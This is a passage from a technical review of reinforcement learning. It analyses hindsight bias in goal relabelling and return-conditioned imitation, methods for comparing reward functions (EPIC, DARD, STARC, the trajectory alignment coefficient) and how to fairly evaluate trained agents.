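The left side is the chance that the next state is s′ among the stored copies with goal g. P(s′ | s, a) is the true chance. P(g | s, a) is the probability that HER attaches goal g to the transition before the outcome is known, and P(g | s′) is that probability once the outcome is known. Relabelling overstates the chance of an outcome by the same factor as the outcome raises the probability that HER chooses the goal.

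On the map with k = 4, HER keeps the original goal in one copy out of five. It attaches G with probability 1/5 + 4/5 × 1/2 = 0.6 after a move to M, and 0.2 after a fall into the pit. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the average probability is 0.4. Among copies labelled with G, the chance of M is therefore 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times its true value, 75% instead of 50%, and the chance of the pit is half its true value, 25% instead of 50%.

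### Attempts to correct the bias

*ARCHER* (Lanka and Wu, 2018) multiplies the rewards of original and relabelled transitions by different numbers, chosen to make the relabelled rewards higher. Lanka and Wu's argument is about the agent's actions, not luck. HER pairs a new goal with an action that the policy might not have chosen for it, which they consider an overestimate of the action's probability. They raise the relabelled rewards to push the policy towards the stored actions.

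This doesn't correct the error on the map. Suppose k = 4 and relabelled rewards are doubled. On both routes, four out of five copies of the final step into G are relabelled, so the average reward for that step rises to 1.8. The estimate becomes 1.22 for the risky action and 1.06 for the safe one, so the agent still chooses the risky action.

Lanka and Wu tested the idea on two simulated tasks, reaching a target with an arm and turning a spinner with a finger. Agents learned faster with higher relabelled rewards and more slowly with lower ones. This held both for a reward of −1 per step and for a reward of 1 on success, so a change in reward scale alone is a less likely explanation. But simulated physics of this kind involves little or no chance, so the improvement probably did not come from correcting for luck. In some experiments, plain HER eventually caught up.

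In *Addressing Hindsight Bias in Multigoal Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2023) correctly point out that choosing goals in hindsight changes the likelihood of the transitions used in training. They propose an algorithm, BHER, to correct for this and report that it outperforms several other methods on robot tasks.

Schramm and colleagues believe the derivation of BHER is wrong because, they say, it assumes that the chance of a transition doesn't depend on the goal attached to it. The map is a counterexample, since the risky action leads to M 50% of the time overall but 75% of the time among copies with the goal G. The assumption does hold in deterministic tasks, so good results on standard simulated robots wouldn't settle the dispute.

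USHER, the method Schramm and colleagues propose, weights each transition to cancel the distortion. On the map, a move to M would have a weight of 1/1.5, or about 0.67, and a fall into the pit would have a weight of 2. The weighted chance of each outcome is then 50% again.

These weights can't help when an outcome is missing altogether. If nobody commands M, the buffer has no falls into the pit with the goal M, and no weight can restore them. USHER therefore draws a share α of its replacement goals at random from all possible goals, regardless of what happened in the episode. The weight becomes

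W = P(g | s, a) / [αP(g | s, a) + (1 − α)P(g | s′)]

With α = 0.01, one of the settings in the paper, about one in 200 copies of the risky action with the goal M leads to the pit, and each of those copies has a weight of 100. The average is correct, but the estimates are noisy because they depend heavily on rare samples. Plappert and colleagues suggested this kind of correction in 2018 and warned that the noise would probably be prohibitive.

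Schramm and colleagues reduce the noise by limiting the weights to between 1/(1 + c) and 1 + c. They found that c ≈ 0.3 worked best, which allows weights from 0.77 to 1.3. The limits bring back some of the bias. With these limits and k = 4, the estimated chance of reaching M from S is 64% when the goal is G, and the risky action's value is 0.58. That is still too high, but it is just below the safe action's 0.59, so the agent makes the right choice.

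USHER also has to estimate the probabilities in the formula, which depend on the goal the agent was pursuing. Its value network therefore takes two goals as inputs: a policy goal, which determines how the agent acts, and a reward goal, which determines what earns a reward. Relabelling changes only the reward goal. A second output of the same network is trained to estimate how likely each goal is to be chosen in hindsight, given the policy goal. USHER needs about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per training batch as HER, although simulation took most of the computing time in the paper's experiments.

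Using separate goals for the policy and the reward removes some of the bias, even without weights. In a continuous goal space, the agent has no chance of landing on exactly the commanded point, so any transition whose policy and reward goals are identical has not been relabelled and is unbiased. In theory, HER with two goals therefore learns the right values for the goals it is given. In practice, a neural network also generalizes from nearby pairs of goals, where the data are biased, and it might need an unrealistic amount of experience to distinguish identical goals from nearly identical ones.

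### How USHER performed

Schramm and colleagues first tested USHER on a small grid much like the map. A short path to the goal crosses a square that stops the robot 75% of the time, while a longer path is safe. HER overestimated its return and took the short path. USHER and ordinary Q-learning predicted their returns correctly and took the longer one.

In a simulated driving task, a traffic light is green for one second, yellow for one and red for four. HER learned to run the red light, while USHER learned to wait. In another task, a car steers around walls while random noise disturbs its controls. HER did well when the noise was low, but its overestimates grew as the noise increased. USHER performed much better at high noise.

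The most difficult test used a simulated robot on wheels that throws a ball at a random target, with a 50% chance of wind. HER and USHER improved at the same rate at first, but HER stalled at a success rate of 55% while USHER reached 75%. USHER's predictions were too low on this task, probably because the robot can't observe the wind, which is set at the start of each episode. The proof that USHER is unbiased assumes that the state contains everything relevant.

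The evidence from a physical robot is much weaker. The robot had to reach a goal by a short route that was sometimes blocked. In simulation, HER succeeded about 50% of the time and USHER nearly always. On the real robot, HER reached four out of ten goals and USHER six. Even if two methods each had a 50% chance of success, they would differ by at least two successes in about half of such comparisons. The researchers also replayed action sequences recorded in simulation, so the robot couldn't react to what happened.

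On the deterministic robot-arm tasks, USHER matched HER, which suggests that the correction barely hurts performance when there is no bias to correct. The simulations are good evidence that hindsight bias can cause bad decisions and that weighting can prevent them. They don't show how common the problem is, because Schramm and colleagues chose most of the other tasks for their risks.

### Does the bias matter in practice?

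Plappert and colleagues wrote that the bias could in theory make training impossible in extremely random environments, but that they had not noticed this in practice. Their robot simulations are deterministic, so this is what we would expect from the second of Blier and Ollivier's theorems. Their experience is good evidence that HER is safe on such tasks, but we can infer little from it about tasks that involve chance.

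Even when chance plays a role, the bias only matters if it changes a decision. Suppose the risky action on the map leads to M with probability p instead of 0.5. At k = 4, the agent estimates this probability as 3p/(1 + 2p). Gambling has the higher true value only if p is above 66%, but the agent gambles whenever p is above 39%. It therefore chooses wrongly when p is between 39% and 66%, and correctly outside that range, though its predictions are still too high. At k = 8, the lower limit drops to 28%.

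The bias may also do little harm if every action is about equally uncertain, as when slight noise affects all of a robot's movements. It is most harmful when the agent can choose between a reliable option and an unreliable one that is sometimes better. Traffic, weather, other people's behaviour and the teleporters in the OGBench mazes all create such choices.

Researchers often avoid the issue by choosing deterministic tasks. *Bias Resilient Multi-Step Off-Policy Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Wu and Chen, 2023) distinguishes hindsight bias from both the overestimation that Double DQN reduces and the off-policy error in multi-step returns. It uses only deterministic environments so that it can study the multi-step error on its own. That is sensible, but a method's success in these tests isn't evidence that it can handle randomness.

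LEO, Matthews and colleagues' method for learning about all goals at once, doesn't choose goals in hindsight. On the map, it would count a fall into the pit as a failure to reach G, and a move to M as progress towards G, as often as each occurs, so the estimated chance would be 50%. In LEO's survival game, the agent sees only part of the world, so outcomes are often unpredictable to it. However, LEO also learns about far more goals from each step than HER does, so its better results there can't be attributed to the absence of hindsight bias.

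Relabelling is also spreading to language-model agents. *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025) describes a system that writes advice for an agent based on its past attempts. Relabelling some failures as successes at other tasks raised the share of successful examples from half to about two thirds and improved success rates on every benchmark in the paper. The system keeps the remaining failures partly to prevent overconfidence.

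Keeping failures isn't enough to remove hindsight bias, though. On the map, HER keeps every failure with its original goal, but the agent still gambles because a lucky episode adds extra successes for G, while an unlucky one adds no extra failures. BREW could help more because it runs the agent again on the relabelled task. The new run may turn out differently, so repeated runs would show how often the agent's success depended on luck.

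### Imitating what came before a high return

A similar error affects agents that learn by imitating their most successful episodes. The best-known example is the Decision Transformer, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021. It trains a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict each action in recorded episodes from the preceding states and actions and the return that the agent went on to collect. An operator then requests a high return, and the model outputs the actions that usually came before such a return, without estimating the value of any action.

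Suppose γ = 0.9 and the recorded episodes on the map come from an agent that chose the risky and safe actions equally often. A perfect model trained on unlimited data would behave as follows.

| Return requested | First action in matching episodes | Average return obtained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | Always risky | 0.45 |
| 0.59 | Always safe | 0.59 |
| 0 | Always risky | 0.45 |

Only lucky gambles earned a return of 0.90, so when the operator requests 0.90, the agent gambles and gets half that. Requesting 0.59 gives a better result. The agent takes the same first action whether the operator requests 0.90 or 0.

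*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives a counterexample with three actions, each chosen a third of the time in the data. One action always gives a reward of 1. Another gives 1 half the time and −6 otherwise, so it averages −2.5. Among episodes with a return of 1, two thirds used the safe action and one third used the gamble, and more data would not change these proportions. An agent that imitates these episodes therefore averages 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17.

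Paster and colleagues also proved that an agent trained this way can consistently deliver a requested outcome only if selecting episodes by that outcome leaves the probability of every transition unchanged. Selecting episodes with a return of 0.90 on the map violates this condition, because it raises the chance that the risky action leads to M from 50% to 100%. A deterministic environment always meets the condition, because the same actions always give the same result.

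The proposed solution, ESPER, replaces the return of each episode with an average over similar episodes. It first sorts episodes into groups that reflect what the agent did but not how lucky it was. To enforce this, ESPER trains one network to predict the next state from the current state, the action and the group, and trains the sorting network to make the group useless for that prediction. It then calculates the average return of each group and trains the agent to imitate actions given that average. On the map, gambles would form a group with an average return of 0.45, and safe episodes would form a group with an average of 0.59. Asking for the highest available return then produces the safe action.

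The table shows each method's best average result on three tasks, scaled so that the highest possible expected return is 1. CQL estimates action values from recorded data.

| Task | Return-conditioned imitation | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling example | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four, unpredictable opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Paster and colleagues ran only three seeds per method, but most of the gaps between methods are large compared with the variation between seeds. CQL did worse than plain imitation on Connect Four, so estimating values isn't always the better choice in a random environment. Paster and colleagues also point out that the usual benchmarks for offline learning are deterministic or nearly so, which had hidden the weakness.

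Imitation based on returns can fail for reasons other than luck. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a proof by Brandfonbrener and colleagues that this approach finds the best policy only if the environment is nearly deterministic, the data include expert behaviour, and each return corresponds to a single best action. Methods based on the Bellman equation need weaker assumptions.

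### Success as a safer target than a high return

Russo (2026) partly defends this kind of imitation in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*. The paper shows that when success is a yes-or-no event and the probabilities are exact, imitating all the episodes that ended in success can never lower the success rate, even in a random environment.

On the map, an agent that chooses each action half the time succeeds in 75% of episodes. Two thirds of its successes come from the safe action, so an imitator chooses the safe action two thirds of the time and succeeds in 83% of episodes. The imitator still takes the risky action too often, because it copies the actions of the lucky episodes but, in Russo's words, "cannot re-create the luck". Each round of imitation doubles the odds of the safe action, so after ten rounds the agent takes the risky action only about once in a thousand episodes.

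Russo also shows that the relative improvement from one round of imitation is, to first order, the squared ratio of the standard deviation of the actions' success rates to their mean, a quantity Russo calls action-influence. On the map, the success rates are 100% and 50%, with a mean of 75% and a standard deviation of 25%, so the improvement is (25/75)² = 1/9, which matches the rise from 75% to 83%. If two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, one round closes only 1% of the gap between choosing at random and always choosing the better action. Action-influence also measures how far the policy moves, so a researcher can detect a failed round because the policy will have hardly changed.

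This guarantee is compatible with Paster and colleagues' counterexample because the two results concern different targets. Suppose a researcher defines success on the map as a discounted return above 0.6. Only lucky gambles qualify, so the imitator always gambles. The chance of a return above 0.6 rises from 25% to 50%, as Russo's theorem guarantees. But the average return falls from 0.52 to 0.45, and the chance of reaching G falls from 75% to 50%. Russo warns that choosing a return threshold this way can speed up improvement on the threshold while moving the agent away from the true objective.

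Goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL) adds a further problem by relabelling each episode with a goal the agent reached and then imitating it directly. HER keeps the original copies, including the failures, but GCSL uses only the successes. If the recorded agent gambled 80% of the time, two thirds of the episodes that reached G would be gambles, and the imitator would still choose the risky action most often. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) identifies this loss of information as GCSL's central limitation and adds negative feedback from the original goal, so that the agent also learns what its actions failed to achieve.

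Developers use the same kind of imitation to train language models when they sample many answers and fine-tune the model on the correct ones. Russo notes that each token has a deterministic effect when a model writes text, because it is added to the text so far. A correct answer therefore can't depend on a lucky response from the environment. This no longer holds when a model searches the web, runs unreliable software or talks to a person, since the same action can lead to different results.

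## Comparing reward functions and the returns they produce

We can compare two returns directly only if they come from the same reward, discount factor, starting states and time limit. If the rewards differ, we need to know how one relates to the other. Suppose one team reports a return of 1.45 on the map with the pit and another reports 0.59. If the first team added the potential-based shaping described earlier and the second used only the reward for arrival, the first agent gambles and the second takes the safe route, so the second agent is better despite its lower return.

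### What each change to a reward preserves

The table shows how changing only the reward affects the expected returns of different policies. "Kept" means the result holds for every task.

| Change to the reward | Best policy | Order of all policies | Differences | Ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by a positive number | Kept | Kept | Multiplied by that number | Kept |
| Add a constant per step, episodes equally long | Kept | Kept | Kept | Can change |
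| Add a constant per step, episode lengths vary | Can change | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| Add potential-based terms, zero at the end | Kept | Kept | Kept | Can change |
| Redistribute an action's reward among its outcomes, with the same average | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Clip large rewards | Can change | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| Add any other bonus | Can change | Can change | Can change | Can change |

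If every episode lasts T steps, adding a constant c to each reward adds cT to every policy's undiscounted return. With discounting, it adds c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), which is also the same for all policies. But if the policy affects how long an episode lasts, the constant adds c times the policy's average episode length to its average undiscounted return, which favours some policies over others.

This is why subtracting 0.2 per step gave the gamble a higher expected return than the safe route on the map when there was no discounting and the pit ended the episode. The safe route takes six steps and the gamble takes 1.5 on average, so adding a constant c to each step's reward makes their expected returns 1 + 6c and 0.5 + 1.5c. Any penalty larger than 1/9 per step therefore puts the gamble ahead. A positive constant rewards delay. With 0.1 added per step and a limit of 50 steps, an agent that wanders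 without ever reaching the goal earns 5, while the safe route earns 1.6.

In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out that when episodes never end and γ is below 1, adding c per step is a form of potential-based shaping, with the potential c/(γ − 1) in every state. This also gives a way to correct the added reward when episodes do end. The potential must then be zero in the final state, so the reward added on the last step must be c/(1 − γ), the value of receiving c forever. With c = −0.2 and γ = 0.9, the reward added on the last step is −2 instead of −0.2, and every policy's return falls by exactly 2.

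Redistributing reward among possible outcomes doesn't change the expected return as long as the average reward stays the same. On the map, a designer could give a reward of 1 for landing in M and -1 for falling into the pit. These outcomes are equally likely, so the added rewards average to zero. The designer needs to know the probabilities to choose rewards that cancel in this way.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof that, in a given environment with endless episodes, two rewards rank all policies identically if and only if positive scaling, potential-based shaping and redistribution can turn one into the other. The expected returns of any policy under two such rewards then satisfy J₂ = aJ₁ + b, where a is positive. The returns of two reference policies under both rewards are enough to work out a and b and convert any other return. For the shaping on the map, a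 = 1 and b = 1. No such conversion exists in general for clipped rewards or added bonuses, so researchers have to evaluate both agents again on a common reward.

### EPIC

Often nobody knows how two rewards are related, because one was learned from demonstrations or from people's choices between pairs of episodes. Researchers usually test a learned reward by training an agent on it and measuring the agent's return under the true reward. This is slow, and a low return could mean either a bad reward or a failed training run.

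An agent can also get a good result from a learned reward that is wrong. Gleave and colleagues imagine a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks A first but C above B. The agent goes to A, as it should. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's least preferred state.

Their alternative, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), compares two reward functions without training an agent. It first converts each reward into a standard form that removes any potential-based shaping, a step called canonicalisation:

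C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random from distributions the researcher chooses. The formula takes the reward for a move, adds γ times the average reward for leaving the new state, subtracts the average reward for leaving the old state, and subtracts a constant. Shaping lowers every reward for leaving s by Φ(s), which lowers their average by the same amount, so subtracting the average cancels Φ(s). Φ(s′) cancels in the same way.

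EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a sample of moves and converts it to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for rewards that match after scaling, about 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for exact opposites.

In an example world with two states, X and Y, the agent can stay or move at every step, episodes never end and γ = 0.9. Reward A gives 1 for moving from X to Y, so the best policy is to move back and forth. Reward B gives 1 for staying in Y, so the best policy is to go to Y and stay there. "Shaped A" is A with potential-based shaping, where the potential is 0 in X and −10 in Y.

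| Move | A | Shaped A | B | Canonical A and shaped A | Canonical B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X to X | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.275 | −0.225 |
| X to Y | 1 | −8 | 0 | 0.275 | 0.225 |
| Y to X | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.225 | −0.725 |
| Y to Y | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.225 | 0.725 |

Under A, the average reward is 0.5 for leaving X, 0 for leaving Y and 0.25 overall. The canonical reward for moving from X to Y is therefore 1 + 0 − 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.275. The EPIC distance is 0 between A and shaped A, and 0.83 between A and B. Without canonicalisation, the distance between A and shaped A would be 0.95, as if they were nearly opposites.

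That last figure depends on which moves are in the sample. If the sample contains only moves out of X, the distance between A and B is 0, because both rewards favour going to Y. If it contains only moves out of Y, the distance is 1. A distance of 0 may therefore mean only that the sample missed the states where the rewards disagree.

Gleave and colleagues also proved a regret bound, which limits how much return an agent can lose by optimizing the wrong reward. If an agent follows the best policy for B, its loss under A is at most

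16K‖A‖₂ D/(1 − γ)

where D is the EPIC distance and ‖A‖₂ measures the size of A's rewards. K is large if the best policies make moves that are rare in the sample. In the example, K = 4 and ‖A‖₂ = 0.5 (as a root mean square), so the bound is about 265. But no policy can earn more than about 5.3 under A, so the bound tells us nothing here. It would become informative only at distances below about 0.016.

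Skalse and colleagues object that the bound depends on the size of the rewards rather than on how much return is at stake. The same formula gives a bound about 13 times as large for shaped A, although the task hasn't changed.

### DARD and the problem of impossible moves

EPIC's formula averages rewards over all pairs of states, including pairs that no single move connects. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward function was not trained on such moves, so its outputs for them are arbitrary, but those outputs still affect the EPIC distance.

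Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) uses a model of the environment to average over plausible moves instead:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

Here S′ is a state that could follow s, and S″ is one that could follow s′. The rest of the calculation is the same as in EPIC.

Wulfe and colleagues built a test reward that matched a shaped version of the true reward on possible moves and gave random numbers on impossible ones. In a simulation where an agent dodges bouncing balls, this reward's distance from the true one was 0.64 under EPIC and 0 under DARD. They also compared two learned rewards for a simulated robot arm. Agents trained on a reward fitted to known reward values had an average true return of 82.3, compared with 32.8 for agents trained on a reward learned from preferences. On a sample of random actions, EPIC placed the preference-learned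 reward slightly closer to the true one (0.165 against 0.182), while DARD correctly placed it farther away (0.064 against 0.050).

DARD has no proven regret bound, and it needs an accurate model of the environment. It mostly measures noise when all nearby transitions have almost the same reward, as they do for a robot that acts many times a second and earns a reward based on distance. The last term of its formula can still include impossible transitions, because S″ follows s′ and not S′.

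Collecting enough moves is also difficult. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) note that a 10×10 grid has at least 10,000 combinations of state, action and next state, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can produce fewer than 400 of them. The missing moves distort the averages in both EPIC and DARD. Their measure, SRRD, adds more averages to the formula to make it less sensitive to these gaps.

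### STARC

Skalse and colleagues designed a family of measures called Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC) metrics, which give a distance of 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies identically. EPIC does not have this property, because it removes shaping but not redistribution. One STARC metric uses the canonical form

C(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − Vπ(s) + γVπ(S′)]

where π is any fixed policy, such as acting at random, and the average is over the states S′ that can follow the action. Taking this average removes redistribution, and using the values Vπ as a potential removes shaping. The method then divides each canonical reward by its overall size and measures the distance between the results. With random actions in the two-state world, it gives the same canonical rewards as EPIC.

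The regret bound for STARC covers all policies. If R₂ ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁, then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

for some constant U that depends on the environment and the metric. The loss is now measured against the range of returns that policies can achieve. Skalse and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound, so a large distance means that some pair of policies exists for which relying on R₂ would be costly. Training might never produce that pair, and a user still needs the value of U to turn a distance into a guarantee.

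They tested the measures on 49,152 pairs of random rewards in random environments with 32 states. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC metric above. The correlation also depended on how size and distance were measured, and one unsuitable choice reduced it to 0.052 for EPIC's canonical form.

STARC is harder to use in large environments because it requires estimating Vπ. Nyanhongo and colleagues argue that this can take about as much computation as the policy training that such measures are meant to avoid. The estimated distances can also be far off. On a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90, on a scale from 0 to 2, between the true reward and a shaped version of it, although the real distance is 0. The estimated distances still put the rewards they tested in the expected order.

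### Comparing a reward with a person's judgement

EPIC, DARD and STARC can all compare any two rewards, but a researcher needs the true reward to check whether another is right. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends such distances for datasets that include true rewards. A designer starting a new task usually has no such data, but may know someone who can judge which behaviour is better.

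Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use this kind of judgement in their trajectory alignment coefficient. A person ranks some episodes, or gambles between episodes, and the reward ranks the same ones by expected return. The coefficient is

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

where P is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree and Q the number on which they disagree. X counts pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y counts pairs tied only in the person's. The result runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

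In their example, a completed car journey has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A car that crashes on one journey in ten has an expected return of 4, so it ranks above staying parked, but a person would probably prefer the parked car. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs, which gives a coefficient of (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. The return for a crash would have to be below −90 to correct the order.

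Potential-based shaping doesn't affect the coefficient if the episodes in each pair have the same distribution of starting states. Otherwise the −Φ(s₀) term differs between them and can reverse their order, so designers should ask people to compare only episodes that meet this condition.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners. Participants saw an expert's ranking of 12 episodes from a 4×4 version of the food-and-water grid, then chose between two reward functions. Each participant worked under all three conditions.

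| Information shown | Chose the better reward | Mental workload (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 65% | 3.19 |
| Rewards and coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
| Rewards, coefficient and a chart of the rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

The differences from the first condition were statistically significant. However, the "expert" ranking came from the number of steps without hunger, the same measure the researchers used to decide which reward was better. The study therefore shows that the coefficient helps people use an accurate ranking, but it doesn't test what happens when the ranking contains mistakes.

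In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) made the task harder and used real human judgements. Eleven practitioners adjusted the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. They all saw 15 pairs of video clips, one researcher's preference within each pair, and the return of each clip under the current weights. Six also saw the coefficient.

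Agents trained on the final rewards of the six participants who saw the coefficient landed on the pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the other five (p = 0.042). These six also reported a 30% lower workload, though they still adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others. Both groups had the information needed to work out the coefficient, so the benefit came from having it summarised. With so few people, the size of the effect is very uncertain. The mean and standard error for the group without the coefficient would be the same if one person's reward had worked perfectly and the other four had failed completely.

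The same researchers then trained a reward model to maximize a smooth version of the coefficient, called Soft-TAC. On the landing task, Soft-TAC reached a 70% success rate, compared with 50% for the standard method of learning from preferences, but this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.29). The evidence was stronger in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where the average best lap was 270.7 seconds with Soft-TAC and 277.7 with the standard method. A few preferences that the model couldn't fit had worsened the standard method's results, whereas Soft-TAC gives such preferences very little influence. This could be a drawback if they reflect rare but important cases.

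### Does a closer reward produce a better agent?

Gleave and colleagues tested this in a maze where an agent has to get around a wall. The table shows each reward's EPIC distance from the true reward, measured on random behaviour and on a mixture of random and expert behaviour. The returns are measured under the true reward and averaged over nine seeds, in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. AIRL learns a reward from demonstrations.

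| Training reward | Distance, random | Distance, mixture | Return, original | Return, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Fitted to reward values | 0.04 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

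Rewards at a small distance from the true reward produced good returns, except for Mirage. Gleave and colleagues designed Mirage to match the true reward everywhere except at a remote spot, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. Random behaviour rarely reaches that spot, so the first distance, which was computed from random behaviour, was small despite Mirage's poor returns. The distances separated good rewards from bad ones but were less useful for ranking the good ones. For example, when the wall moved, the reward learned from preferences produced better agents than the true reward.

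Even a distance of 0 doesn't guarantee equal results after training. In the bouncing-balls simulation, agents trained on the true reward had an average return of 9.6, while those trained on a shaped version averaged 12.0. As in the lava experiments, shaping changed how well the agents learned, which these distances don't measure.

The strongest evidence against using distance as a predictor comes from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, which measured the EPIC distance between rewards written by language models and the rewards supplied with 14 simulated robot tasks. The correlation between distance and benchmark score was −0.08 on ten robot-arm tasks and +0.08 on the other four, although it ranged from about −0.4 to +0.4 on individual tasks. Repeated revision didn't bring the rewards closer to the supplied ones. On the robot-arm tasks, the distance fell significantly in only 1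 of 40 combinations of method and task and rose in 10.

This contradicts the maze results less than it might seem to. The comparison included few really bad rewards, since the average distances for the written rewards were all between about 0.2 and 0.45, whereas random rewards had distances of 0.65 to 0.74. The supplied rewards are also engineered, and on the robot-arm tasks the benchmark score was a success rate. The samples came only from competent agents, so they contained little about the situations that an agent just starting to learn has to learn from.

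The alignment coefficient has a related weakness. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses it to compare a learned reward with the true one, partly because it covers the ranking of all episodes, not just the highest-ranked ones. But agents are trained to find the highest-ranked behaviour, so mistakes at the top of the ranking matter most. Suppose a reward ranks 100 episodes correctly except that it puts the worst one first. It disagrees with the true ranking on only 99 of 4,950 pairs, so its coefficient is 0.96, yet an agent that successfully optimized this reward would learn the worst behaviour.

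Nyanhongo and colleagues suggest using reward distances to screen candidate rewards before training. The evidence for this use is stronger than the evidence for using the distances to choose between candidates that are all reasonably close to the true reward.

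## Testing and comparing trained agents

To find out which of two trained agents is better, researchers have to score both on the same task with the same reward, and repeat the training often enough to tell a real difference from luck. Distances between reward functions don't show which agent is better.

### What a fair test keeps the same

A fair test scores every agent on the task reward, whatever reward it learned from, and leaves out the shaping, novelty bonuses, clipping and relabelled goals used in training. The starting states, time limit and rules for ending an episode must also be the same for every agent. On the map with the pit, a limit of five steps would give the safe route a success rate of zero and leave the risky action at 50%. If the agents take goals as inputs, the evaluator should state how often each goal comes up and use the same mix for every agent, since a different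 mix can reverse their ranking.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar followed these rules in their MiniGrid experiments. Each agent attempted 20 held-out maps every 20,000 training steps and 100 at the end.

The final test used two versions of each policy. The greedy version always takes the most probable action, while the stochastic version samples an action from the policy's probabilities. For five agents trained on the sparse reward in LavaCrossing, the stochastic version succeeded in 76% of episodes, ran out of time in 22.2% and died in 1.8%. The greedy version never died, but it succeeded in 62% of episodes and ran out of time in the other 38%. In all of those timeouts, the agent was stuck in a loop, which a random action can sometimes break.

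The difference can also go the other way. On the map, an agent that takes the risky action 40% of the time succeeds 80% of the time, but its greedy version always takes the safe route and always succeeds. If the probability of the risky action rises to 60%, the stochastic agent's success rate falls only to 70%, while the greedy version's drops to 50%. Researchers should therefore say which version they tested, and ideally report both.

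Researchers also have to decide in advance which point in training to report. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) found that some papers reported an agent's best score during training, while others reported its final score. This difference was largely why an algorithm called CURL appeared to be better than an older one, DER. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way as CURL, its results were far better than those published for CURL.

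Picking the best of several noisy scores inflates the result even if the agent never changes. Suppose an agent on the map always gambles, and a researcher tests it on 20 episodes at each of ten points in training. The best of the ten success rates will be about 67% on average, although the true rate is 50% throughout. Testing the winner again after choosing it corrects this. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), which uses language models to evolve learning algorithms, retested its winning algorithms on nine tasks, and on seven of them the new scores were lower than those from the original selection.

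### Comparing predicted values with returns

Many agents predict their own return, so an evaluator can check whether they expect too much:

gap = predicted value at the start − average discounted return then achieved

On the map, the HER agent with k = 4 predicts 0.675 and achieves 0.45, a gap of 0.225. Schramm and colleagues reported this gap, with the opposite sign, alongside success rates when they tested USHER. Other researchers compare predictions with returns over more states. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) compared the average prediction for 10,000 states with the average return from 1,000 episodes that started in states from the replay buffer. Nagarajan and colleagues used every state and action in the completed test episodes.

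The prediction and the return must refer to the same reward, discount factor and policy. It is easy to get this wrong when episodes have a time limit. Suppose an agent receives −1 per step until it succeeds, γ is 0.98, and episodes last 50 steps. If the learning algorithm treats the time limit as an interruption, the correct value for an agent that never succeeds is −50. But the discounted rewards within one episode add up to −31.8, so a perfect prediction would look too low by about 18.

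The evaluator also needs enough episodes. A gamble on the map returns either 0.9 or 0, so the average over 20 episodes has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of about 0.10. A gap of 0.225 is then a little over two standard errors, compared with five if the evaluator runs 100 episodes.

Leaving out failed episodes can make an overestimate look like an underestimate. The HER agent's successful gambles return 0.9, so on those episodes alone its prediction of 0.675 looks too low by 0.225. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) checked predictions on a real robot, using only successful episodes in which a person had stepped in to help. In the parts where the robot had performed poorly, the standard method's predictions were still too high, by an average of 0.019 to 0.114, depending on the task. The robot's returns would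 probably have been lower without the help, so the real overestimate was probably larger.

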